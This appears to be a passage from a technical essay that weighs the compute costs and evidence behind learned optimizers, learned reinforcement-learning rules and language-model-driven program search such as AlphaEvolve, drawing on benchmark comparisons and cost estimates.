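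Suppose a small run takes one chip-hour with Adam and VeLO saves three quarters of it. Meta-training took about 2.9 million chip-hours, so VeLO would need about 3.9 million such runs to save that much compute. If each user would otherwise have tried 15 learning rates with Adam, VeLO saves 14.75 chip-hours per task and needs only about 200,000 tasks. That is still a lot, but conceivable for a free tool that a whole field might adopt. So most of the case for VeLO depends on the claim that it needs no tuning.

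*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, by a group mostly at the University of Edinburgh, tested that claim a year later. It compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers on four tasks from the MLCommons benchmark: recognizing images, reconstructing MRI scans, predicting clicks on advertisements and predicting properties of molecules. The hand-designed optimizers used default settings, with no tuning for the task. The study had three main findings.

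VeLO does have a setting that needs tuning, because the user must tell it in advance how many steps the run will take. With the number that fit the full time allowance, it reached the target training loss on the molecules but missed it on the advertisements. With 75% of that number, the reverse happened. Either way, it reached only one of the four training targets in time, though it reached three validation targets. The criticism is a little harsh, since anyone who lowers Adam's learning rate on a schedule must also choose a length, but the true length of the run is the obvious choice and should at least have worked.

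At the end of training, after equal numbers of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss only on the molecule task. On the image task, its training loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for plain Adam, although its validation loss was the lowest of the six optimizers. It was also no faster than the others at reducing training loss.

Four tasks is a small sample, and default settings for a task like ImageNet already reflect years of other people's tuning. Even so, a comparison with untuned baselines should have favoured VeLO, and the claimed fourfold speedup didn't appear. The study attributes this to the 83 original test tasks being more similar to the meta-training tasks than the MLCommons ones were. If so, much of the measured gain was specific to tasks like those used in meta-training, and the outer loop's compute can't be justified by spreading it over many new tasks.

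### Celo2 and the parts it borrows

Celo2, which appeared in February 2026, took 4.5 GPU-hours to meta-train, about 650,000 times less chip time than VeLO. Meta-training used only very small networks, trained on four sets of images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. Each inner run lasted at most 2,000 steps, and the outer loop updated the optimizer every 50 steps with persistent evolution strategies, which avoid the bias of short windows. Moudgil and colleagues then used the optimizer to train language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than any network in meta-training.

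One step of Celo2 goes like this:

1. Update running averages of the gradient, much as Adam does.
2. For each parameter, feed these statistics into a small network, which outputs a raw update.
3. Orthogonalize the update for each weight matrix, an operation that comes from the hand-designed optimizer Muon.
4. Rescale the update to a standard size.
5. Multiply it by a learning rate that the user has chosen, and apply AdamW's weight decay.

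Only step 2 is learned. Parameters that don't form matrices, such as the offsets in each layer, get ordinary Adam updates. People set the learning rate and its schedule, and Moudgil and colleagues think this is a large part of why Celo2 scales. Its predecessor, Celo, learned the schedule too, and they attribute its failure on large tasks to that. A version of Celo2 with no orthogonalization and no Adam also trained a GPT-2 model stably, but to a higher loss. So the learned network works without Muon's orthogonalization, but part of Celo2's final performance comes from human design.

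Celo2 reached a lower loss than AdamW on language models of 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. On ImageNet, it matched VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps, even though only VeLO's meta-training included ImageNet pictures. On Atari games, it did about as well as a tuned AdamW, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores.

There is some reason to doubt Celo2's lead over AdamW. By default, the team tried seven learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.001 for each optimizer. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark, generally reports best rates of 0.004 to 0.008 for models with 520 million parameters, well above that range. The best rate depends on batch size and model details, so the discrepancy may only reflect different setups. But if AdamW's best rate was outside the tested range, Celo2 beat a weakened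 baseline.

The 4.5 hours of meta-training used at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, assuming the GPU ran at full speed. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on 13 billion tokens took about 10²⁰ FLOP, so saving 1.5% of the compute on one such run would make up for the meta-training. As with Primer, testing takes more compute, since trying seven learning rates at that size would use nearly 500 times as much as the meta-training.

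A follow-up in July 2026 worked on the outer loop itself. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, argue that if every inner run starts from scratch, meta-training keeps going over the early steps, which the optimizer soon handles well, and neglects the later ones, where it fails. Their method, ELO, saves the state of the inner run at its lowest loss and often starts the next run from there. This made meta-training unstable, so they added a teacher. The outer loop minimizes

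$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{imitation}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{task}}$$

where the first term measures how far the learned update differs from the teacher's in direction and size, and the second is the ordinary loss on the task. During meta-training $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, so the optimizer first copies the teacher and then tries to improve on it. For Celo2, the best teacher was Muon. The whole procedure took under 7 hours on one H100 GPU.

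The retrained Celo2, which contains Muon's main operation and learned by imitating Muon, reached a lower loss than both AdamW and Muon on language models of 30 and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, the largest size tested, it still beat AdamW and the original Celo2, but Muon had the lowest loss. Outer loops risk this failure to transfer to larger scales whenever their inner runs are tiny. On images, the learned optimizers also tended to overfit unless the team altered the training pictures more heavily than was needed with AdamW.

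### Muon, the hand-designed rival

Adam treats a weight matrix as a list of separate numbers. Muon treats it as a matrix. Like Adam, it keeps a running average $M_t$ of the gradient, and then it breaks that average down into its singular value decomposition:

$$M_t = U_t \Sigma_t V_t^\top, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t U_t V_t^\top$$

$U$ and $V$ contain the directions in which the matrix acts (this $V$ is unrelated to Adam's), and $\Sigma$ contains the strength of each. Muon orthogonalizes the update, which means it keeps the directions and discards the strengths. If the averaged gradient has strength 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, plain gradient descent moves 100 times as far in the first, while Muon moves equally far in both. Directions that rarely appear in the data therefore get much larger updates. Computing the exact decomposition at every step would take too long, so Muon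 approximates the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called the Newton–Schulz iteration.

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024 and demonstrated it in speedruns, contests to train a small model to a set score in the shortest time. Its components were already in the literature. Shampoo, from 2018, used matrices to rescale gradients, and Tuddenham and colleagues orthogonalized gradients by exact decomposition in 2022. A speedrun is also an outer loop, in which people change the training recipe, train the small model again and keep whatever is faster. A fair count of the compute used to develop Muon would include those runs, just as Strubell and colleagues counted the thousands of jobs run to develop one hand-designed system.

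Researchers disagree about how much compute Muon saves. Ruan and colleagues cite work reporting that it is nearly twice as fast as Adam across many model sizes, and note that several companies now use it for production language models. Wen and colleagues found a much smaller speedup. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the amount of data that is optimal under the Chinchilla scaling law. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time, repeating the process until no change helped. For the largest, they extrapolated the best settings from those of the smaller models.

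Much of the speedup claimed for new optimizers came from comparing them with a poorly tuned baseline. Changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe doubled the training speed of a 100-million-parameter model, as large a gain as was claimed for many new optimizers. The fastest optimizers, including Muon, were all matrix-based. They were at most 1.4 times as fast as a properly tuned AdamW at the smallest model size, and about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters.

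Wen and colleagues measure speedup in tokens, not time. A speedup of 1.4 saves 29% of the tokens, and a speedup of 1.1 saves 9%. Well-implemented matrix-based optimizers take up to about 10% longer per step, so at the largest size this overhead could cancel most or all of the saving. Their ranking also depends on the amount of data. With eight times the recommended amount, two other matrix-based optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook Muon.

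Another benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues, even ranked two refinements of Adam above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's smaller batches, which favour optimizers that average out noise, and to less thorough tuning of the larger models. That is plausible, but it means that two careful teams with different hardware can rank optimizers differently. The choices of an outer loop that selects optimizers automatically would vary with hardware in the same way.

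It could also be choosing by the wrong measure. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained nearly 600 models of 30 to 600 million parameters, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on narrower data) in 29,000 runs. Muon always gave the lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models did better after fine-tuning on a score that counted both what they learned and what they forgot. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at 10 for the largest. The Chinchilla ratio is about 20, so AdamW would be the better choice for a 600-million-parameter model trained at that ratio and intended for fine-tuning.

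Ruan and colleagues found the opposite for models of 124 and 354 million parameters. Models trained with Muon did better on the new tasks after fine-tuning, but the comparison did not penalize forgetting. Nearly every outer loop for optimizers minimizes the loss of the current training run, so neither result would have affected which optimizer it selected.

### Lion, found by program search

A learned optimizer is a black box. The alternative is to search for a formula. Lion, which Chen and colleagues at Google published in 2023, came from an evolutionary search over short programs, similar in spirit to the Primer search. The rule that emerged is simpler than Adam:

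$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left[\operatorname{sign}\left(\beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1) g_t\right) + \lambda w_t\right]$$

$$m_{t+1} = \beta_2 m_t + (1-\beta_2) g_t$$

Here $w$ is a parameter, $g$ its gradient, $m$ a running average and $\lambda$ the weight decay. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus, so apart from weight decay, every parameter moves by the learning rate at each step. Lion stores one running average instead of Adam's two, which saves 4.8 gigabytes of memory for a model with 1.2 billion parameters in 32-bit precision.

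*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the search evaluated 30,000 programs for a single random seed, even though it started from hand-designed optimizers. The Primer search evaluated about as many. If each evaluation used 0.01% of the compute of a final run, one seed would use as much compute as three final runs. At a saving of 5% per run, it would take 60 runs to recover that compute.

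Chen and colleagues reported that Lion outperformed Adam on a wide range of tasks, but its advantage nearly disappeared when Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer in their benchmark. Lion and the other optimizers that treat each parameter separately were about as fast as AdamW, with average speedups below 1.2 times. Lion's best weight decay was about 0.6 and AdamW's was about 0.1, so a test that gives both the same value puts one of them at a disadvantage. Lion still saves memory, which is useful but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. The larger gains came from human-designed rules that treat each matrix as a whole.

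### Learned rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives rewards. Nobody tells it the right action, so its learning rule must determine more than the step size. Most hand-written rules have the agent predict how much reward will follow from a situation or an action, then use those predictions to adjust its policy (the way it chooses actions). A search over learning rules can vary both what the agent predicts and how it learns from the predictions.

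One early approach searched over formulas. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a population of about 300 agents that produced good loss functions after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations, which took about three days on ordinary processors. The search needed little compute because the training environments were simple and it began with hand-designed algorithms such as DQN, a method for learning Atari games.

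Oh's 2020 paper *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* used a neural network as the learning rule. An outer loop trained the network only in toy environments, where it developed its own substitute for reward predictions. Agents using the trained rule could then learn Atari games, though the paper reports only "non-trivial performance."

DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published in *Nature*, is a much larger version of the same idea. Besides its policy, each agent outputs several predictions with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes in those predictions along with the rewards, and defines the loss that the agent then minimizes. In effect, it sets the targets for both the predictions and the policy. The outer loop runs as follows:

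1. Start a large population of agents, each in its own environment, with one meta-network that they all share. At first the meta-network is random, and so is the rule.
2. Let the agents act, and update each one with the loss that the meta-network supplies.
3. Measure how well the updated agents perform, and differentiate back through their updates to find how the meta-network should change.
4. Change the meta-network and continue.

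Step 3 uses outer gradients, whereas VeLO and Celo2 used random perturbations. Differentiating through the learning of hundreds of agents takes a lot of memory, so the team recalculated intermediate results instead of storing them, used lower precision and moved parameters off the chips when they weren't needed.

The first rule, Disco57, was learned from the 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark, so good results on those games are training-set results for the rule. The transfer tests are stronger evidence. In them, the team froze the rule and used it to train new agents in environments not used in the outer loop, namely ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. For the second rule, Disco103, the team added both sets to the training environments and moved the transfer tests to Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three games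 with quite different observations and actions.

Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing rules on several of these benchmarks. It also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than the outer loop had used. The rule improved as they added environments, as the pro-loop reading of the bitter lesson predicts. But the added environments were also harder, so comparing Disco57 with Disco103 can't separate the effect of number from that of difficulty. The predictions tracked useful things, such as large rewards some way ahead and how random the agent's future actions would be.

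### What the search method costs

All of these projects compare a learned rule with hand-written ones. Goldie and colleagues compared the ways of finding a rule with each other. They applied five methods to several parts of a reinforcement-learning system, including its optimizer and the term that limits how far the policy can move in one update. Black-box learning is what VeLO and DiscoRL do. Three others take a finished black-box rule and distil it, meaning that they train something else to imitate it: a network of the same size, a smaller network or a formula. The fifth asks a language model, here OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose new rules in code and shows it the results. They summarize the differences roughly, without hours or FLOP:

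| Method | Training experience needed | Time to find the rule | Time to run the rule | Copes with complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | High | Slow | Slow | Best |
| Distilling into a network of the same size | None extra | Slow | Slow | Good |
| Distilling into a smaller network | None extra | Medium | Medium | Good |
| Distilling into a formula | None extra | Medium to slow | Fast | Poor |
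| Proposals from a language model | Low | Fast | Fast | Medium |

Distillation needs no new experience because it trains on synthetic inputs, but someone must already have spent the compute to train the black-box rule. The language model saves the most because it needs only tens of evaluations, while a blind program search needs thousands.

The language model's rules also transferred well in some tests. For the term that limits policy updates, they did worst in the environments used for the search and best in new ones. This is partly due to the generality of PPO, the hand-designed algorithm that the search started from, because the rules stayed close to it. For an optimizer with a dozen unusual inputs, both the language model's proposals and the distilled formulas failed badly, and only the black-box rule and the networks distilled from it still worked. The team couldn't use a language model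 for one rule because there was no hand-written equivalent to start from.

The optimizers that the language model proposed also need a learning rate tuned for each new environment. In the break-even rule, this moves compute from the one-time search to the downstream runs, where it is needed every time. With 15 trials per environment and a few hundred environments, tuning could easily use more compute than the search. Celo2 also moves compute downstream by leaving the learning rate to the user.

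These comparisons are also noisier than they look. Goldie and colleagues found each rule with a single run of the outer loop because repeats would have taken too much compute. Their 16 repeats per environment measure how much results vary between agents trained with the same rule, but not how much they would vary if the search were run again. The language model was also a small one from early 2025, so its failures with complicated inputs may not occur in newer models.

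### Why the two fields may differ

The best hand-designed optimizer still beats the learned ones at the largest size tested, and the outer loop that used the most compute produced the least useful result. In reinforcement learning, a learned rule is competitive with the best hand-designed rules, and more outer-loop training seems to help. This difference has several possible explanations, not all of which favour reinforcement learning.

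One explanation is that reinforcement-learning rules have more room for improvement than optimizers. In ordinary training, the gradient already shows how to reduce the quantity that matters, and the optimizer only determines how to use it. People have been refining optimizers for decades, so the remaining gains may be small. A reinforcement-learning rule also has to define the quantity to minimize, and Goldie and colleagues note that the field often borrows algorithms from other kinds of learning that don't fit it well. Celo2's Atari result supports this explanation. Celo2 replaced only the optimizer inside a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and only matched AdamW, whereas DiscoRL replaced the loss itself.

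How closely the outer loop's training tasks resemble the final use also matters. Running thousands of complete language-model training runs inside an outer loop takes too much compute, so Celo2 had to be trained on tasks with 8 × 8 images and then applied to a model a million times larger. DiscoRL's outer loop, by contrast, could train agents directly on Atari games. VeLO fits this pattern, since it did very well on small tasks like those it was trained on and poorly elsewhere.

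The third possibility is that DiscoRL's lead would shrink if a benchmark tuned the hand-written reinforcement-learning rules equally well. Claims of a twofold speedup were common for optimizers until other people tuned the baselines that thoroughly, and then most of the gain disappeared. The DiscoRL results come from the team that built it. Even with a smaller lead, its transfer to new games would be impressive.

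Even if DiscoRL's lead is real, the saving may apply to only a small part of the compute. Its transfer tests are all in games and simulated worlds, whereas Wen and colleagues put pretraining at over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek V3, a large language model from late 2024. Reinforcement learning has become a larger part of language-model training since then. If a discovered rule worked there as well as it does in games, savings across many more training runs could offset the compute used to find it.

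## Controlled tests of program search by language models

The Primer and Lion searches changed programs at random and went through 25,000 to 30,000 candidates each. In newer outer loops, a language model reads an existing program and proposes the change. An evaluator runs and scores the new version, and the loop keeps those that do well. Researchers call this code evolution or program evolution. Since the model can already program, the loop should need fewer candidates, but every proposal now requires compute to run the model.

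### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, present the best-known example, a Google DeepMind system for improving algorithms. The user starts by writing a description of the problem in ordinary language and a first program, typically a naive one, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with the system. The user also normally provides the evaluator, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to fitness in natural selection. The loop then goes:

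1. Take some of the better programs from a database of earlier attempts and put them into a prompt.
2. Have a language model propose changes to the code. AlphaEvolve uses two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one (Flash) for breadth and a more powerful one (Pro) for depth.
3. Compile and run the new program, check that it is correct and score it.
4. Add it to the database if it ranks high enough, and start again.

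A loop that always built on its single best program would soon produce only small variations of it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives two remedies. Island models keep several populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported trials of its AlphaEvolve system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. One search for faster ways to multiply matrices needed 15 successive changes to the code, which a model is unlikely to get right in a single answer.

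### What each candidate costs

If proposing a candidate costs $p$ and one evaluation costs $e$, a search that evaluates each of $N$ candidates $k$ times costs

$$M = N(p + ke)$$

Language models can generate candidate programs at little cost. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, on five mathematical problems. The model charges for 800 candidates were between $13 and $23, or about two cents per candidate.

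Evaluation can be a small part of a search's cost or nearly all of it. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. If timing a kernel takes 10 seconds on a GPU that costs $2 an hour, each evaluation costs about half a cent. A search over 800 kernels then costs about $20, most of it for proposals. If evaluating each candidate instead requires training the 100-million-parameter language model from the first section, which takes about nine GPU-hours, each evaluation costs $18. The search then costs about $14,400, of which only $16 is for proposals. By the break-even rule, a result that saves 1% of downstream compute recovers the cost of the search after $2,000 of that compute in the first case and $1.44 million in the second.

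The kernel search takes little compute because measuring a kernel's speed doesn't require training a model. The evaluator measures one small part of a training run, so each inner run uses a tiny fraction of the final run's compute.

Time can be a tighter limit than money. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that the evaluator is often the bottleneck, since some problems allow each candidate up to 1,000 seconds. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* limits a customer to 100,000 programs, run at most 30 at a time over at most seven days. A customer could use the whole allowance only if programs averaged no more than about three minutes each. If each program took nine hours, fewer than 600 would finish in the week.

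Better models help mainly by lowering $N$. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor from 2023, used small models and drew millions of samples, so each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can work with thousands of samples, and a single evaluation can run for hours on AI chips.

### More candidates for the same money

TurboEvolve, which Yang and colleagues built on OpenEvolve, reduces $p$ by requesting $K$ different candidates in one answer. Each prompt contains the problem and several earlier programs, and most systems process all that text to get one candidate. If the shared text takes 4 units of compute and each new program takes 1, five separate calls take 25 units and one joint call takes 9. TurboEvolve starts with $K = 5$, raises $K$ by two if three rounds in a row add nothing to the database, and lowers it by two if three in a row all add something.

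A test on five mathematical problems and three GPU kernels compared TurboEvolve with OpenEvolve and two other systems, using two Gemini models and spending the same amount on model charges for each system. TurboEvolve had the best result in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and model, and the second best in the other. When TurboEvolve and OpenEvolve evaluated equal numbers of programs, TurboEvolve's charges were 71% lower on average, and its results were better in 13 of the 16 combinations.

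The joint calls also seem to give better candidates, presumably because the model generates each one with its earlier suggestions in context. On one problem, Yang and colleagues compared joint calls with separate calls from the same starting text. Both versions evaluated about 798 programs, and the joint calls' result was nearly 5% better. On a circle-packing problem, the first of seven candidates improved on its parent 9% of the time, and at least one of the seven did so 33% of the time.

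But the equal budget in the main comparison covers only model charges. A system that pays 71% less per candidate can evaluate roughly three and a half times as many for the same money, and so uses far more evaluator compute. This hardly matters for a mathematical problem that takes seconds to check. In the example with $18 training runs, cutting the proposal charges from $16 to $5 would save less than 0.1% of the total. (The team also ran supplementary comparisons that matched evaluator compute.)

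Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, compared their system with two open-source systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, using the same settings and number of evaluations. Their system found the best solution on six of nine problems. With a small open-weight model, it also beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on two circle-packing problems, at about a tenth of the cost of using leading commercial models. Assumpção and colleagues then removed components one at a time and concluded that the gains came from how the components work together.

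Both sets of headline results compare one elaborate system with others, so they can't show whether a search needs to be elaborate at all.

### Random sampling on the same budget

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two simple methods as the same kind of control that Li and Talwalkar had run for architecture search. Random sampling asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling asks for a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran without errors, and asks for another batch. Neither method uses the central idea of evolution, which is to favor high-scoring programs when generating new ones.

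| Task | Equal budget | Evolutionary system | Random sampling as good or better | Sequential sampling as good or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 of model charges | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Rules for hard optimization problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours on one GPU | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Sequential sampling did at least as well as the evolutionary system on most tasks in every row of the table. The team had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, so a difference of one or two problems means little. Still, sequential sampling's score of six out of nine equals CodeEvolve's score against its two rivals. The problem sets only partly overlap, and Gideoni and colleagues count ties in sequential sampling's favor, but beating ShinkaEvolve is weak evidence that a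 search needs a complex method.

Human input to the search mattered more. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square includes expert hints, such as placing circles at the corners and edges. It reached its published result in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them. If each system keeps its own prompt, a comparison can therefore credit the search method with gains that came from its designers' knowledge of circle packing.

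Changing the problem's formulation had an even larger effect. On the uncertainty inequality problem, AlphaEvolve and every method in the test lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the evaluator to cover a broader class of functions, and all the methods reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget, an improvement about 20 times as large. This matches the finding from architecture search that most of the gain can come from the search space, which people design.

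Simple methods with a $20 budget did not match AlphaEvolve on the kissing-number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found 593, whereas the three methods with $20 budgets found 402 to 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, and Gideoni and colleagues did not rerun it, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the two. They expect their results to hold for larger budgets, and cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving theorems, at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

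### Do simpler systems gain more from better models?

*SimpleEvol* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues from the bitter lesson that elaborate search systems will become less useful over time. In most such systems, people write the rules for when the language model should combine two programs, when it should alter one and which programs to keep. Zhu and colleagues see these rules as the kind of built-in human knowledge that Sutton warned about. Their system keeps a single lineage of programs and leaves nearly everything else to the model.

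They score how much of a system is hand-designed as

$$\text{AHI} = M + K + \log_{10}(1 + Q)$$

where $M$ is the number of components that steer the search (not the search cost), $K$ the number of different kinds of request to the model, and $Q$ the number of model calls in a typical search. SimpleEvol scores 6.0, FunSearch 6.9 and two evolutionary systems, EoH and ReEvo, 8.9 and 9.1. SimpleEvol made about 1,000 calls and EoH 828, so the simpler system isn't simpler because it asks the model less often.

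The team ran the systems with ten language models on three optimization problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. For each system, they fitted a straight line relating its performance to the model's average score on four standard benchmarks. They used the slope to measure how much the system's results improved with a better model. The less hand-designed the system was, the steeper its slope.

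However, the slope depends partly on how well a system performs overall, as well as on how much it gains from better models. Zhu and colleagues define performance as $1/(g + \epsilon)$, where $g$ is the average gap between the solutions found and the best known ones, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Suppose system A always ends with half the gap of system B. A better model shrinks both gaps by the same proportion, yet A's slope is twice as steep. Zhu and colleagues report that SimpleEvol also gave the best results with most of the ten models. That is a good reason to use it, but some of its steeper slope may come from this general advantage.

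When Yang and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with the newer Gemini 3 Flash, TurboEvolve's best score improved on five of eight tasks. The best score of OpenEvolve, which has fewer controls, improved on six. This difference is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' claim but far too small to confirm it, especially since the budgets changed with the model.

If the claim is right, it mostly supports reading the bitter lesson as a case for training bigger models, as the AgentNAS results did. But SimpleEvol still proposes and tests about a thousand programs, so this would be evidence only against complicated outer loops.

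### Fast kernels that don't speed up the model

By the cost formula, a kernel is the ideal target for program search, since timing one takes seconds. But kernel speed is only a proxy for the goal, which is a faster model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one kernel 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. This implies that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time.

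Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FASTKERNELS*, tested how much of such gains remains when the kernels run in full models. They gave five AI agents 133 operations taken from 11 working models and asked for kernels faster than those in production software. Four of the agents produced kernels that were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast, depending on the agent and the type of operation. The researchers then put each agent's winning kernels into the full models. Only 22 of 110 such combinations ran correctly without changes. Most of the failures with a known cause were conflicts with the compiler or crashes on inputs that the isolated test had not included. After the researchers removed the kernels that caused failures, the best average speedup was 1.25 times.

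The next table covers the round in which each agent worked on every operation separately. The overall score is the product of speed, correctness and the share of model types that still work, so an agent that left the production kernels unchanged would score 1.

| Agent | Agent-hours | Tokens (billions) | Models that still work | Their speed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA | 1,751 | 12.3 | 11 of 11 | 1.13× | 1.11 |
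| Dr. Kernel | 53 | 0.03 | 9 of 11 | 0.98× | 0.63 |
| AKO | 1,421 | 5.5 | 7 of 11 | 1.15× | 0.42 |
| Claude Code | 1,171 | 4.4 | 6 of 11 | 1.09× | 0.35 |
| Codex | 253 | 1.0 | 5 of 11 | 0.96× | 0.11 |

Only KDA scored better than leaving the models unchanged. Dr. Kernel came second largely because it found few winning kernels and so broke fewer models. An engineer would keep the kernels that help and discard the rest, so these scores understate the value of the work. Testing kernels in isolation takes less compute but is misleading, because Claude Code did as well as KDA or better on that test and still failed to beat the unchanged models.

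KDA and Claude Code use the same Claude model, but KDA adds a planning stage and a second model that reviews the code. KDA did better, which counts against the view that human-designed structure holds good models back. But KDA also used nearly three times as many tokens, which could explain its lead, and nobody tested whether Claude Code would catch up if given the same number.

KDA, AKO and Claude Code each took about 1,800 to 2,500 agent-hours, including a second round that built on the first. Oliaro and colleagues ran no evolutionary search. They say AlphaEvolve and a similar system at Meta are not publicly available, and they judged that running OpenEvolve on 133 operations would exceed their budget, because the cost of an agent's work on each operation would grow with population size and the number of generations.

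That reasoning holds if every candidate needs hours of an agent's time, but OpenEvolve normally makes one model call per candidate. In Yang and colleagues' kernel tests, 100 candidates cost between $2 and $10. At $10 per operation, 133 operations would cost about $1,300, and if each candidate took a minute to compile and time, the evaluations would need about 220 GPU-hours. Production kernels are harder than the ones in those tests, and 100 candidates may be too few, but the search looks affordable for a project of this size. The only evidence of how well it would have worked is a remark by AKO's developers, who were not neutral, that search-based methods did far worse than direct agents in a 2026 kernel contest.

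### When every candidate trains a model

In the machine-learning competitions that Gideoni and colleagues used, each candidate program trains a model, so the outer loop edits training code. The evolutionary system, AIDE, was built for such competitions. Sequential sampling and AIDE each beat the median human entrant in eight of the ten, while random sampling did so in four. Random sampling had done much better on the mathematical and optimization problems, so seeing earlier attempts seems to matter more for training code. (Each method had a single 24-hour run per competition, and the models were small enough to train repeatedly on one GPU.)

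*Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) reports the time and compute used by a loop of this type. The system evolves the instructions and skills given to a fixed coding agent (OpenAI's Codex, running GPT 5.4). Each iteration takes 40 to 60 minutes, including the agent's coding session and GPU training. A complete run of 15 iterations uses 20 to 30 GPU-hours, plus the agent's model calls. At the same rate, 800 iterations would take three to five weeks and 1,100 to 1,600 GPU-hours. When evaluation includes training, the search has to be short, and the quality of each proposal matters much more than the rule for choosing among them.

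An outer loop can also rewrite the agent itself. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* mentions several such systems, including SICA (2025), in which a single agent edits its own code. No network needs training, but evaluation still takes a lot of compute because the new agent has to attempt a set of test problems, each requiring many model calls.

Gideoni and colleagues examined the cost of a simpler version, in which the loop designs a scaffold, a program that organizes calls to a model to answer a question. Evaluating one scaffold typically costs $1 to $10. Testing about 50 scaffolds with ADAS, a well-known system, costs about $300.

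Most of that money went to choosing between scaffolds whose scores differed by chance. To keep costs down, these systems usually score each scaffold on only about 100 answers, so a scaffold can win by luck. Gideoni and colleagues tested three search methods on competition mathematics. The chosen scaffolds were more than 10 points less accurate on new questions than on the questions used to select them. On the new questions, all three methods did worse than a trivial hand-made scaffold that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The hand-made scaffold lost only about 5 points, so harder questions explain at most part of the larger drop.

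This is the factor $k$ again. Reducing the standard deviation of a score to half a percentage point would take more than 60 answers per question, over 20 times the usual number, so the $300 search would cost over $6,000. Retesting only the best fifth of the scaffolds costs half as much as testing them all thoroughly. With that method, random sampling found a scaffold that did about as well as taking the most common of ten answers, a design that anyone could write in a few minutes.

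### What the equal budgets leave out

Each of these comparisons holds a different cost equal:

| Comparison | Held equal | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, main test | Model charges | Evaluator compute |
| Assumpção and colleagues | Settings and number of evaluations | Model charges per evaluation |
| Gideoni and colleagues, mathematics | Model charges | Evaluator compute |
| Gideoni and colleagues, competitions | Hours on one GPU | Model charges |
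| Oliaro and colleagues | Task and test tools | Agent-hours and tokens |

When evaluations are cheap, searches with equal model charges have nearly equal total costs. When each evaluation is a training run, equal model charges are nearly irrelevant, and equal GPU time is the better measure if the model calls are cheap. When coding agents work for hours on each candidate, model calls and evaluations are both expensive, so a fair test has to add their costs together.

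None of the budgets includes human work. Google DeepMind says that its team set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both can be true, because writing a first evaluator takes much less time than learning what it fails to capture. If formulating the problem brings much larger gains than search, as in the uncertainty inequality, the experts' months of work may account for much of what AlphaEvolve gets credit for.

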